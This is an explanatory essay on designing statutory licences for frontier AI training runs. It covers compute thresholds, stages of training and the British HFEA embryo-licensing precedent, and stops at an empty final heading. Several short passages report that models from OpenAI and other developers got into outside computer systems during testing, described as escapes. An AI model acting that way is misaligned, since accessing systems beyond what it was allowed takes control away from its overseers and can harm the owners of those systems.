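# Licensing frontier AI training runs: the design of statutory regimes and regulators

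## What a licence is and what happens in a training run

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that is otherwise unlawful, usually for a set period and on conditions. Proposals to license frontier AI would require a company to get a regulator's consent before it carried out the largest training runs. A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and only a handful of companies make them.

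Governments already license other work that is dangerous or morally contested. Britain licenses research on human embryos, and many countries require official approval for nuclear plants, new medicines and aircraft. Advocates of AI licensing often start from these examples. The United States, where several leading developers are based, has no federal licence for AI training.

### The ladder of legal controls

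A legislature that worries about an activity can choose among several controls. The table runs from the mildest to the strictest.

| Control | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Nothing in advance, but whoever causes an injury may have to pay for it | A person who falls from a badly made ladder sues the manufacturer |
| Disclosure | Tell buyers or the public certain facts | A food company lists allergens on the packet |
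| Registration | Tell the authority who you are and what you do; the authority has no power to refuse | A British café registers with the local council before it opens |
| Certification of a product | Show that a design meets a standard before you sell it | A child's car seat carries an approval mark |
| Licensing of a person or firm | Show that you are fit for a kind of work, then do it as often as you like | A driver passes a test and may then drive any ordinary car |
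| Licensing of an activity | Get permission for one particular piece of work | A householder obtains planning permission for one extension to one house |
| Prohibition | Do not do it at all | Nobody may smoke inside a British pub |

Real regimes combine these approaches. An airline flight involves a licensed pilot, a certified type of aircraft and an airline with its own operating licence, and passengers can still sue if something goes wrong.

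Regulation changes most when the authority gains the power to refuse. Under liability or ordinary enforcement, a company may go ahead until somebody else shows that it broke a rule or hurt someone. Under a licence, it may not go ahead until it has shown whatever the statute requires, so the burden of proof moves to the applicant. This matters most when the evidence is thin or the regulator is slow, because a doubtful project then has to wait. Supporters and opponents of licensing mostly disagree about whether making projects wait by default is worth the drawbacks.

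At a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a burden on licence applicants modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). A developer would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Scientifically qualified outsiders would review it.

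A licence also gives the regulator powers after approval. It can set conditions, such as a duty to report accidents, and it can let the licence expire or revoke it for a breach, even if no one has been harmed. At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that you can sue the maker of a faulty ladder, but you cannot simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. He wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its licence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that an agency should have that power.

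*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026, makes the usual argument for a control as strict as licensing. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds rely on money to make good the harm afterwards, which it cannot do for a catastrophe. The argument is sound, but it supports any control that acts before the harm, including product certification, and it carries weight only if catastrophic harm is a realistic prospect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. It warns that licensing the systems of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

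### How a company makes a frontier model

To start a training run, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, and it often rents them. Microsoft, for example, supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Two firms may therefore share responsibility for one training run.

The parameters begin as random numbers, and the model can do nothing useful. In the first training run, which developers call pre-training, a program feeds the model text and other data in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token. The program measures the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Engineers save copies of the parameters during the run, and can stop at any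 saved copy, test it, and resume. A regulator could therefore require a pause at almost any point, but no point in the process is clearly the right one.

The usual measure of a run's size is total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. For models of the common design, two numbers give a fair estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter and every token, which is 2 operations. To work out how each parameter contributed to the error, it performs about twice as many again, which is 4 more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

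6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If 20,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that run would last about 52 days.

A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can report the estimate in advance. That makes computation a convenient trigger for legal duties, whatever threshold a legislature picks. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out abandoned experiments and any later training that nobody adds to the token count. The unit is also easy to confuse with a similar one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, defines FLOPs as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed. A statute with the same mistake would cover fast data centres instead of large training runs.

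Pre-training yields a model that continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training, meaning all training after that first large run, turns it into a product. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described how OpenAI did this for GPT-4, its leading model at the time. People rated the model's answers, and further training on those ratings pushed it towards safer and more useful responses, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers can also reward a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. They can repeat post-training many times from the same saved parameters, so one expensive pre-training run may produce several models with different abilities.

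Evaluation overlaps with all of this. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. Outside specialists tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, which is known as red teaming, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Testing is now harder to regard as the safe part of the process than it was in 2023. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times from September 2026, recounts several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside computer systems during tests.

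Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, either before release or instead of it. Anderljung and colleagues noted early that this blurs the line between development and deployment. A developer might profit from what a model invents without ever selling the model. The concern has since grown, because a company can use an unreleased model to work on its successor. OpenAI gave "AI-accelerated AI development" as its reason for seeking binding rules in 2026.

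A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the parameters on its own machines and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, which lets it watch for misuse and shut the service down. Or it can publish the parameters, making the model open-weight, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and no regulator can recall the copies.

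Developers retrain models already in use and connect them to new tools, and outsiders build on them too. Marcus told the senators that a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, someone built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave systems like ChatGPT access to source code and the internet. A licence that covered only the training of the underlying model would not have addressed the security risks that worried him.

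### Where a licence could attach

A legislature could therefore require permission to operate the data centre, begin the first run, begin a large round of post-training, use the model internally, release it, or substantially update it. Smith groups the options into hardware, training and deployment, and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences might fit together. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. A single licence could instead cover everything from the start, with conditions at each stage. Or the law could require a licence only for release and make it depend on the developer's conduct during training.

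A regime could license the firm, with one thorough review followed by many runs, or license the activity, with a decision on each run. Frontier companies train, adjust and retrain models continually, so licensing each run could require a great many decisions unless the law specified precisely which runs counted.

The timing of a licence involves a trade-off. Before the first run there is no model to test, so an applicant can show only its plans, security, past conduct and results from smaller models. By the time of release the regulator can examine the model, but the developer may already have taken much of the risk. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a frontier model trained in a poorly secured data centre. A licence for release would not prevent that theft, or an escape during testing of the kind reported in 2026.

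Anderljung and colleagues leaned towards licensing deployment first, with development licences as a possible complement. They found some precedents for controlling development. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Both involve physical objects that inspectors can examine, which makes them easier to regulate than a set of parameters that can exist in many copies.

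### How licensing entered AI policy

The idea reached a wide audience at the May 2023 hearing. Asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", together with safety tests and independent audits. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do in 2023. Later accounts tend to drop this qualification. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with much of his proposal. She wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular high-risk uses, and went no further on licensing than to say that it could "potentially" apply to some tools. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate by use alone.

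*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, followed in July and set out the options in more detail, from voluntary certification through fines to licences. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the co-authors. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung and two co-authors, Schuett and Trager, called suspicion of industry bias "healthy" and left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at that time.

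In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that proposed an independent body to oversee companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licence would depend on programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. Yet the same passage required companies to "register", and Altman had referred in his written testimony to "licensing or registration requirements". Registration differs from licensing because a company that only has to give the body its details needs nobody's permission to train. In much of the 2023 debate, participants did not make clear which they wanted.

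Enthusiasm for licensing then faded. In May 2025 Altman told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while laws requiring developers to publish their safety plans passed. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered a federal review of models before release. However, the order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

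Opinion shifted again in September 2026, after the incidents in testing. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The request also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate would amount to a licence if a public authority decided when a model could be deployed, but would be much weaker if the company decided. A week before the request, OpenAI's president had described its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as the start of the AGI era. By Altman's reasoning in 2023, that was when a licence would become necessary. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reports that critics close to the White House accused the large developers of seeking rules that would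 protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), written after the November 2026 elections, describes the bill as in effect a permit system.

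## How Britain licenses research on human embryos

Since August 1991 it has been a crime in the United Kingdom to create a human embryo outside the body, or to keep or use one for research, without a licence. The regulator that decides who gets a licence is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created the HFEA and gave it its powers. Both the UK Government and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describe the Act as a world first. The HFEA also licenses fertility clinics under related rules.

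### What the Act forbids

Section 3 bans anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo without a licence. "Embryo" here means a live human embryo outside the body, including an egg still being fertilised. Research on eggs or sperm alone needs no licence. Parliament also barred the regulator from licensing several activities.

| Conduct | Legal position | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
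| Creating a human embryo, or keeping or using one for research | Lawful only under a licence | 2 years |
| Creating, keeping or using an embryo that mixes human and animal material | Lawful only under a licence | 10 years |
| Keeping or using a human embryo after fourteen days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is sooner | No licence can allow it | 10 years |
| Placing a human embryo in an animal | No licence can allow it | 10 years |
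| Placing in a woman an embryo with altered DNA | A crime, apart from treatments that regulations allow for preventing serious mitochondrial disease | 10 years |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information to get a licence | A crime | 2 years |

(The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout.)

The fixed bans narrow the HFEA's job. A committee considering a gene-editing experiment does not have to decide whether Britain should allow genetically altered babies, because Parliament has already made it a crime to put the embryo in a woman. Breaking that law would require a clinic, a doctor and a patient. An AI regulator that approved a training run would have much less protection against later misuse, because anyone who obtained the finished parameters could run them on rented machines in another country.

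A licensed person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. A junior researcher also has a defence if she followed instructions and reasonably believed that her supervisor's licence covered the work.

Breaching a licence condition is not a listed offence, but doing work that falls entirely outside the licence is a crime because that work is unlicensed. For a lesser failing, such as poor records, the HFEA has to act through the licence itself.

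### What an applicant has to show

A research licence depends on two tests, which the HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) calls the necessity test and the intended purpose test.

To pass the purpose test, the work must appear to the HFEA to be "necessary or desirable" for one of eight aims in the 1990 Act. Four concern disease: knowledge about serious disease, treatments for it, the causes of congenital conditions, and ways to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation. Three concern reproduction: infertility, miscarriage and contraception. The eighth is to learn more about how embryos develop. The HFEA may also accept basic research whose results might one day help with serious disease, and regulations can add further aims. Most serious embryology would fit at least one of these aims, so the HFEA probably rejects few applications on this test.

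The necessity test is more demanding. The HFEA must be satisfied that the research requires human embryos, so the applicant has to explain why the research cannot use mice or laboratory cell lines instead.

Both tests would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Developers train general-purpose models so that nobody has to decide in advance what they are for, so a list of approved purposes would exclude almost nothing. A regulator could ask whether a smaller model would be enough, but a developer trying to outperform earlier models at everything can always answer that it would not. A licence for AI training would need a different main test, most likely one based on risk.

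The limits on each licence are easier to copy. A research licence covers one project at one site under one supervisor for at most three years, whereas a clinic's licence can last five. No licence can cover both treatment and research. On the ladder of controls described earlier, the HFEA licenses an activity, and it considers the person and the premises when deciding.

The supervisor is the "person responsible", a named individual whom the HFEA must judge to have suitable qualifications, experience and character. Section 17 of the 1990 Act makes this person responsible for the suitability of staff, equipment and practices, and for compliance with the licence conditions. The licence holder can be someone else, including a company or a hospital trust, but these duties remain with the person responsible.

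The HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022) require that people who donate eggs, sperm or embryos be told the nature of the research before they consent. Other standard conditions require a unique label on each embryo and forbid its use in any other project.

The HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* sets out the application process. The researcher makes an informal enquiry, obtains approval from an independent research ethics committee, completes a self-assessment for the person responsible, and pays a fee of £500 to £750. Outside experts then review whether the research falls within the Act, whether its aims require human embryos, and whether it needs the number and type of embryos requested. If their reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a Licence Committee decides. The committee considers applications every other month, and the HFEA aims to process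 most within four months of receiving a complete file.

Four months is a reasonable wait for approval of a three-year project. The training run in the earlier example would take about 52 days, so a regulator working at the HFEA's pace would need more than twice as long to approve the run as the developer would need to complete it. Licensing could still work, because developers plan large runs well ahead, but approving every later round of training separately would be very hard.

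### What the HFEA can do after it grants a licence

After it grants a licence, the HFEA can issue binding directions under section 23 of the Act. It can also add, remove or change licence conditions on its own initiative, or suspend or revoke the licence.

The grounds for revocation include false or misleading information in the application, a person responsible who fails in her duties or proves unsuitable, premises that no longer meet the standard, and "any other material change of circumstances". An AI statute would particularly need a ground like the last, because a developer may discover halfway through training that a model can do something nobody predicted in the application.

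Before the HFEA revokes a licence, changes it without a request or refuses an application, it must give notice with reasons, and the people affected have 28 days to ask to respond. If the decision goes against them, they have another 28 days to demand reconsideration by an appeals committee, which decides the matter afresh. They can then appeal to the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, but only on a point of law, so judges do not rule on whether an experiment needs embryos.

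The HFEA can suspend a licence faster than it can revoke one. If it reasonably suspects that there are grounds for revocation, and thinks the licence should stop at once, it can suspend the licence for up to three months and then renew the suspension. The holder can ask for reconsideration within 14 days, but the licence stays suspended in the meantime. This may be the most useful part of the procedure for AI, because it lets the regulator stop the work before hearing the holder's objections.

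Only applicants and people connected with a licence have these rights. Someone who thinks the HFEA should have refused a project cannot demand reconsideration and would have to challenge the decision in court by other means.

### One application: gene editing at the Francis Crick Institute

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, made the first British request to edit the genomes of human embryos, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. The HFEA would have had to refuse a few years earlier, because the original Act did not allow a research licence to cover altering the genetic structure of any cell in an embryo, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform's *First Report*. Parliament lifted that ban, and laboratories could apply from October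 2009, according to the HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017).

The HFEA had first licensed the project in 2005 and had been renewing the licence for three years at a time. The researchers derived stem cells from donated embryos and studied which genes were active in them. Niakan now wanted to use CRISPR/Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable particular genes in very early embryos and observe the effect. She would begin with OCT4, a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cells that build the body. The existing licence did not cover this method, so she had to apply to the HFEA again even though her laboratory was already approved. A licence for AI would similarly need to require new approval for large rounds of post-training.

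Two inspectors visited on 20 October. Their report, attached to the HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016), records that over the three-year licence the laboratory had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which 118 were good enough to use. Staff logged the culture and handling of each one. An incubator for the new work stood in a room shared with other research groups, and it had no lock. Niakan promised to have one fitted before anybody used the incubator.

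Inspection like this works because each embryo is a physical object that has its own record and is kept in a known room. If an inspector at an AI company found 118 saved copies of a model's parameters, she would have no simple way to tell whether there were others.

One of the two expert reviewers questioned whether the team would get enough normal embryos at the right stage, and at first could not support the research. The other asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible and whether the team had enough experience with the technique. Another suggestion was to silence genes by RNA interference, which leaves the DNA uncut. Niakan answered each point in writing and estimated how many embryos each step would need.

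The Licence Committee met on 14 January 2016, with four members, including a bishop, and a legal adviser. It accepted that the supply of embryos might limit the project but held that feasibility should not affect its decision. It preferred CRISPR to the alternative because other studies suggested that the method was efficient and precise. It found the use of human embryos necessary because they contain gene products that mouse embryos lack at the same stage, and because stem cells cannot reproduce everything that happens in an embryo. It accepted that the project served three of the statutory aims: developing treatments for serious disease, increasing knowledge of embryo development, and addressing infertility. It acknowledged that the benefits for patients were long-term.

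The application lacked the ethics approval that the HFEA's rules required, because the research ethics committee had told Niakan to wait for the HFEA before she applied for approval of the gene editing. After some discussion, the ethics committee agreed to look at the request within 35 days of 11 December, which put its deadline one day after the HFEA's meeting. The legal adviser told the HFEA's committee that it could adjourn or approve the application with a condition. The committee renewed the licence for three years but barred all the new work until the HFEA's staff had received and acknowledged proof of ethics approval.

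Engineers would call that a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until the regulator allows it to continue. Niakan's own plan also had stages, each of which depended on the results of the one before, and the committee cited them as a reason not to shorten the licence. But she could move to the next stage on her own judgement. The committee asked only to see her annual data and to be the one to decide any further applications for the project.

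The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February. *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reported fears of "designer babies", and the HFEA noted in its announcement that transferring research embryos to a woman is illegal. In 2017 Niakan's team published its first results in *Nature*, reporting that embryos without working OCT4 generally failed to develop properly.

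### How Britain built the system

Britain took nine years to set up its licensing system. The world's first IVF birth took place in Oldham in 1978, according to the UK Government's *Human Tissue and Embryos Bill*. IVF left embryos in laboratories, and no specific law governed them. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Her sixteen-member committee, which included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, reported in July 1984. It recommended a statutory authority to license both treatment and research, with a fixed fourteen-day limit on keeping embryos.

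Three members opposed any research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. Parliament was also divided. In early 1985, a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to stop embryo research won a large majority at its first major vote in the House of Commons but then ran out of parliamentary time.

With a ban in prospect, the publicly funded Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected the clinics and researchers who submitted their work and gave or withheld approval under published guidelines, but it had no legal power to stop anyone. In 1989 it became the Interim Licensing Authority, a name that showed its sponsors expected a statute to replace it. The Commons voted 364 to 193 in April 1990 to let research continue, the Act became law that November, and the HFEA took over in August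 1991.

The voluntary body is a weaker precedent than it looks for the voluntary testing of AI models that the White House chose in June 2026. The British scheme covered a small profession, many of whose members depended on public research money and on their colleagues' approval. They also knew that Parliament might well ban their work if the scheme failed. AI developers raise their own capital, and none of them faces a comparable threat. The voluntary years do seem to have given British clinics and laboratories practice, since they had already spent six years applying for licences and receiving inspectors when the HFEA opened.

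### How well it has worked

The UK Government reviewed the law in 2006 and concluded that the Act had worked well, had let science and medicine flourish within agreed limits, and had promoted public confidence. But the government was judging its own country's statute, and it is hard to know how much of the success was due to licensing. Embryo research might have gone as smoothly under a simpler law with the same fixed bans.

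The Crick case is better evidence that the HFEA can handle a technique that did not exist when Parliament wrote the Act. The HFEA put the request to use it through expert review and inspection, and reached a reasoned decision in about four months. But Niakan was a cooperative applicant at a leading institute, so her case is poor evidence of how the system would cope with an applicant who hid something or was rich enough to contest every step.

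The regulator has been more critical. The HFEA's *Regulatory reform* (2022), a discussion paper on fertility clinics that does not state official policy, says the regulator has too few options between leaving a licence alone and taking it away. The HFEA can write recommendations and call meetings, but its only further powers, for serious breaches, are to suspend or revoke a licence or impose extra conditions. It cannot impose fines. The paper adds that the HFEA may suspend or vary a licence only where it has, or suspects, grounds to revoke it.

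The text of the Act supports the complaint about suspension. The complaint about conditions looks overstated, since section 18A(5) lets the HFEA add or change them without any such grounds. The lack of fines is a real gap, and the paper proposes a "ladder of escalation" to fill it.

The problem would be worse in AI, where there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the main penalty were loss of the licence, as Senator Graham wanted, a regulator would have to respond to a late incident report by threatening to close one of them, and nobody would believe the threat. A frontier AI statute would need fines and partial suspensions from the start, such as an order to stop one training run while the rest of the business continued.

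The paper's second criticism is that the person responsible may carry heavy legal duties without the authority to make a clinic's owners comply. Many private clinics used to belong to the doctor who ran them, so the person with the duties also had the power to change things. Clinics now often belong to larger groups, some of them financed by private equity. The Act does not define who counts as a suitable licence holder, and the HFEA does not examine the owners of private clinics or their finances.

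A named safety officer at a large AI company would be in the same position. If the chief executive wanted a training run to continue, the officer could object or resign, but could not stop it unless the statute gave her that power. An AI law that borrowed the role of "person responsible" would have to give the officer that power or assign the role to the chief executive.

### Warnock as a model for AI

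Several people have suggested that AI needs its own Warnock committee. Verity Harding, who formerly led public policy at DeepMind, makes the case at length in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She mainly draws on the committee's process, in which a group with varied backgrounds, under a chair from outside the science, hears the arguments in public and proposes limits, and elected politicians settle them. She also argues that clear limits helped British science because researchers knew what they could do and the public trusted them. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, offered Warnock as a model for AI in the House of Lords in January 2026.

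Britain's current controls on AI are much weaker than the HFEA's controls on embryo research. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, can examine models but has no regulatory powers, so it cannot forbid anyone to train one.

An inquiry would be the easiest part of the precedent to repeat, but it probably would not achieve as much, because the dispute before Warnock's committee was mainly moral. Its members broadly agreed about what an embryo was and what researchers wanted to do with it, but disagreed about whether it was right. A society can settle a dispute like that with a compromise that most people will accept. Much of the dispute about frontier AI is about facts, such as what the next model will be able to do and whether its developer can control it. A compromise between two forecasts may be wrong even if most people accept it.

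An AI inquiry could still settle questions such as how much risk the public will tolerate and who should bear the burden of proof, but only for Britain. Britain could set its own rules in 1990 because embryo research under looser rules abroad did not endanger anyone in Britain. A British licence for AI training would leave the country exposed to models trained elsewhere, including in the United States.

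## Deciding which training runs would need a licence

A statute that makes unlicensed work a crime has to define in advance which work it covers. This was fairly easy for work on embryos, because a human embryo begins with fertilisation and stays separate from every other embryo. Developers build an AI model in overlapping stages, often starting from a model they already have, so it has no such natural beginning.

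The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving further training to an earlier model, V3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, counts the two as one model in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), because developers make more post-trained variants than anyone can easily track. It acknowledges that some variants could be significant in their own right. That simplification is acceptable for statistics, but a licensing authority would have to decide whether permission to train V3 also covered R1.

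Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers also create new systems by combining models or connecting them to other software (scaffolding). If the law treated every small change as creating a new model, developers would constantly need approval, but a definition that covered fewer changes might miss important ones.

Legislatures have looked for a measurable proxy for danger. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, the model's abilities and the size of the company.

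### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate other models (European Commission, 2025). Developers can contest the presumption by showing that a model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and explain how they estimated the training compute (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

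California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher than the European one. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be above the European threshold but well below California's. Under both laws, crossing the threshold triggers duties such as reporting, but neither law requires permission to train.

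Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, as a rough proxy that its supporters chose to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No experiment showed that models become dangerous at that level. A rough proxy is a reasonable basis for a reporting rule, but a weaker one for a ban on unlicensed training runs.

A developer's advance estimate of its compute depends on what the law counts. Suppose that the developer in the example trains its model on text written by a larger model. The larger model has 2 trillion active parameters and writes 20 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps the best 15 trillion. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the text costs

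2 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the law counts only the computation used to train the new model, the total is still 3.6 × 10²⁵. If it also counts the computation used to write the training text, the total is 1.16 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions of this kind. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A developer may try a new technique that achieves nothing. Future models may keep learning while customers use them, so that all their computation is arguably training. A model above the threshold might also produce a more efficient design for a successor that stays below it. A statute could settle all of these questions, but states may settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to design their runs to stay just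 below the threshold.

A cumulative total causes a further problem for licensing. A developer might start a run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence and then cross 10²⁶ in post-training. Under a reporting law it would file a report at that point, but under a licensing law it would have done nine-tenths of the work without permission and would commit a crime by continuing. The statute would therefore have to apply to the total a developer plans or expects, including post-training.

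### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C₀ ÷ rᵗ

after *t* years. The real rate is uncertain and varies between tasks, so the table shows threefold and sixfold yearly falls. The last column shows how the largest training run would grow at 4.6 times a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates in its median scenario. All three start at 10²⁶ FLOP.

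| Years later | Same capability, threefold fall | Same capability, sixfold fall | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, barely above the European threshold. If it falls sixfold each year, the compute needed will drop below that threshold in about 15 months.

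Meanwhile, the largest run has grown about twentyfold in two years. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ is too high to cover everyone who can build the model that originally worried the legislature, and too low to single out the companies at the frontier. Changing the figure in either direction fixes one of these faults but worsens the other. The threshold has to fall over time if the law aims at a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, but rise if it aims at unknown dangers in the most capable models. A statute that does not say which of these aims it serves will be hard to update sensibly.

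### Where compute and capability come apart

The calculation above assumes that efficiency improves smoothly, but the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was more abrupt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its o1 model to work through a problem before answering.

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train, a first for the GPT series, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new methods, they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need only $20 million of pre-training under the new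 ones, with the same spending on post-training. Epoch warns that these figures are rough.

Epoch AI's database puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch believes GPT-5 used less. If that is right, a licensing law with California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered OpenAI's leading model of summer 2025. The GPT-4.5 estimate is loose because OpenAI has not given Epoch enough information to calculate the figure directly, so GPT-5 was at best probably below the threshold. Epoch also expected the drop in compute to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large share of training compute, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything, and Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more than GPT-4.5.

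Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide when a modified model needs fresh approval. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (*General FAQ*). In Epoch's illustration, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training and makes up for a tenfold cut in pre-training compute. An outside company could therefore transform an open-weight model while staying well below the one-third threshold. That threshold sensibly spares small businesses paperwork, but it would be far too high for a licensing law.

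Developers can also get a capable model from a small final run through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's compute does not count towards the small model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 appeared. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's mini reasoning models probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put them below even the European threshold. A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, but then a great many modest models would need licences.

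Merging models takes even less computation, because it involves almost no training. A developer can average the parameters of two models that came from the same original, and the result may combine some of their skills. A rule that counts only new computation would put the merged model's total near zero.

Finally, a model's capability can depend on computation used after training. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, so the same model can be more or less capable depending on how much computing power its user can afford. Developers can also run many models in parallel and divide a task among them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are really less dangerous than one large model. A training licence would not address these uses of computation unless it carried conditions on how the model is used.

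*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) concludes that laws built around large pre-training runs could lose their effect just as new methods, such as those used to build reasoning models, increase the risk. Caputo wrote it in January 2025, when several companies had reportedly found their latest large runs disappointing. The warning about reasoning models has held up well, but large runs may still matter, because a developer still needs a strong pre-trained model to apply these methods to.

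### How many models a threshold would cover

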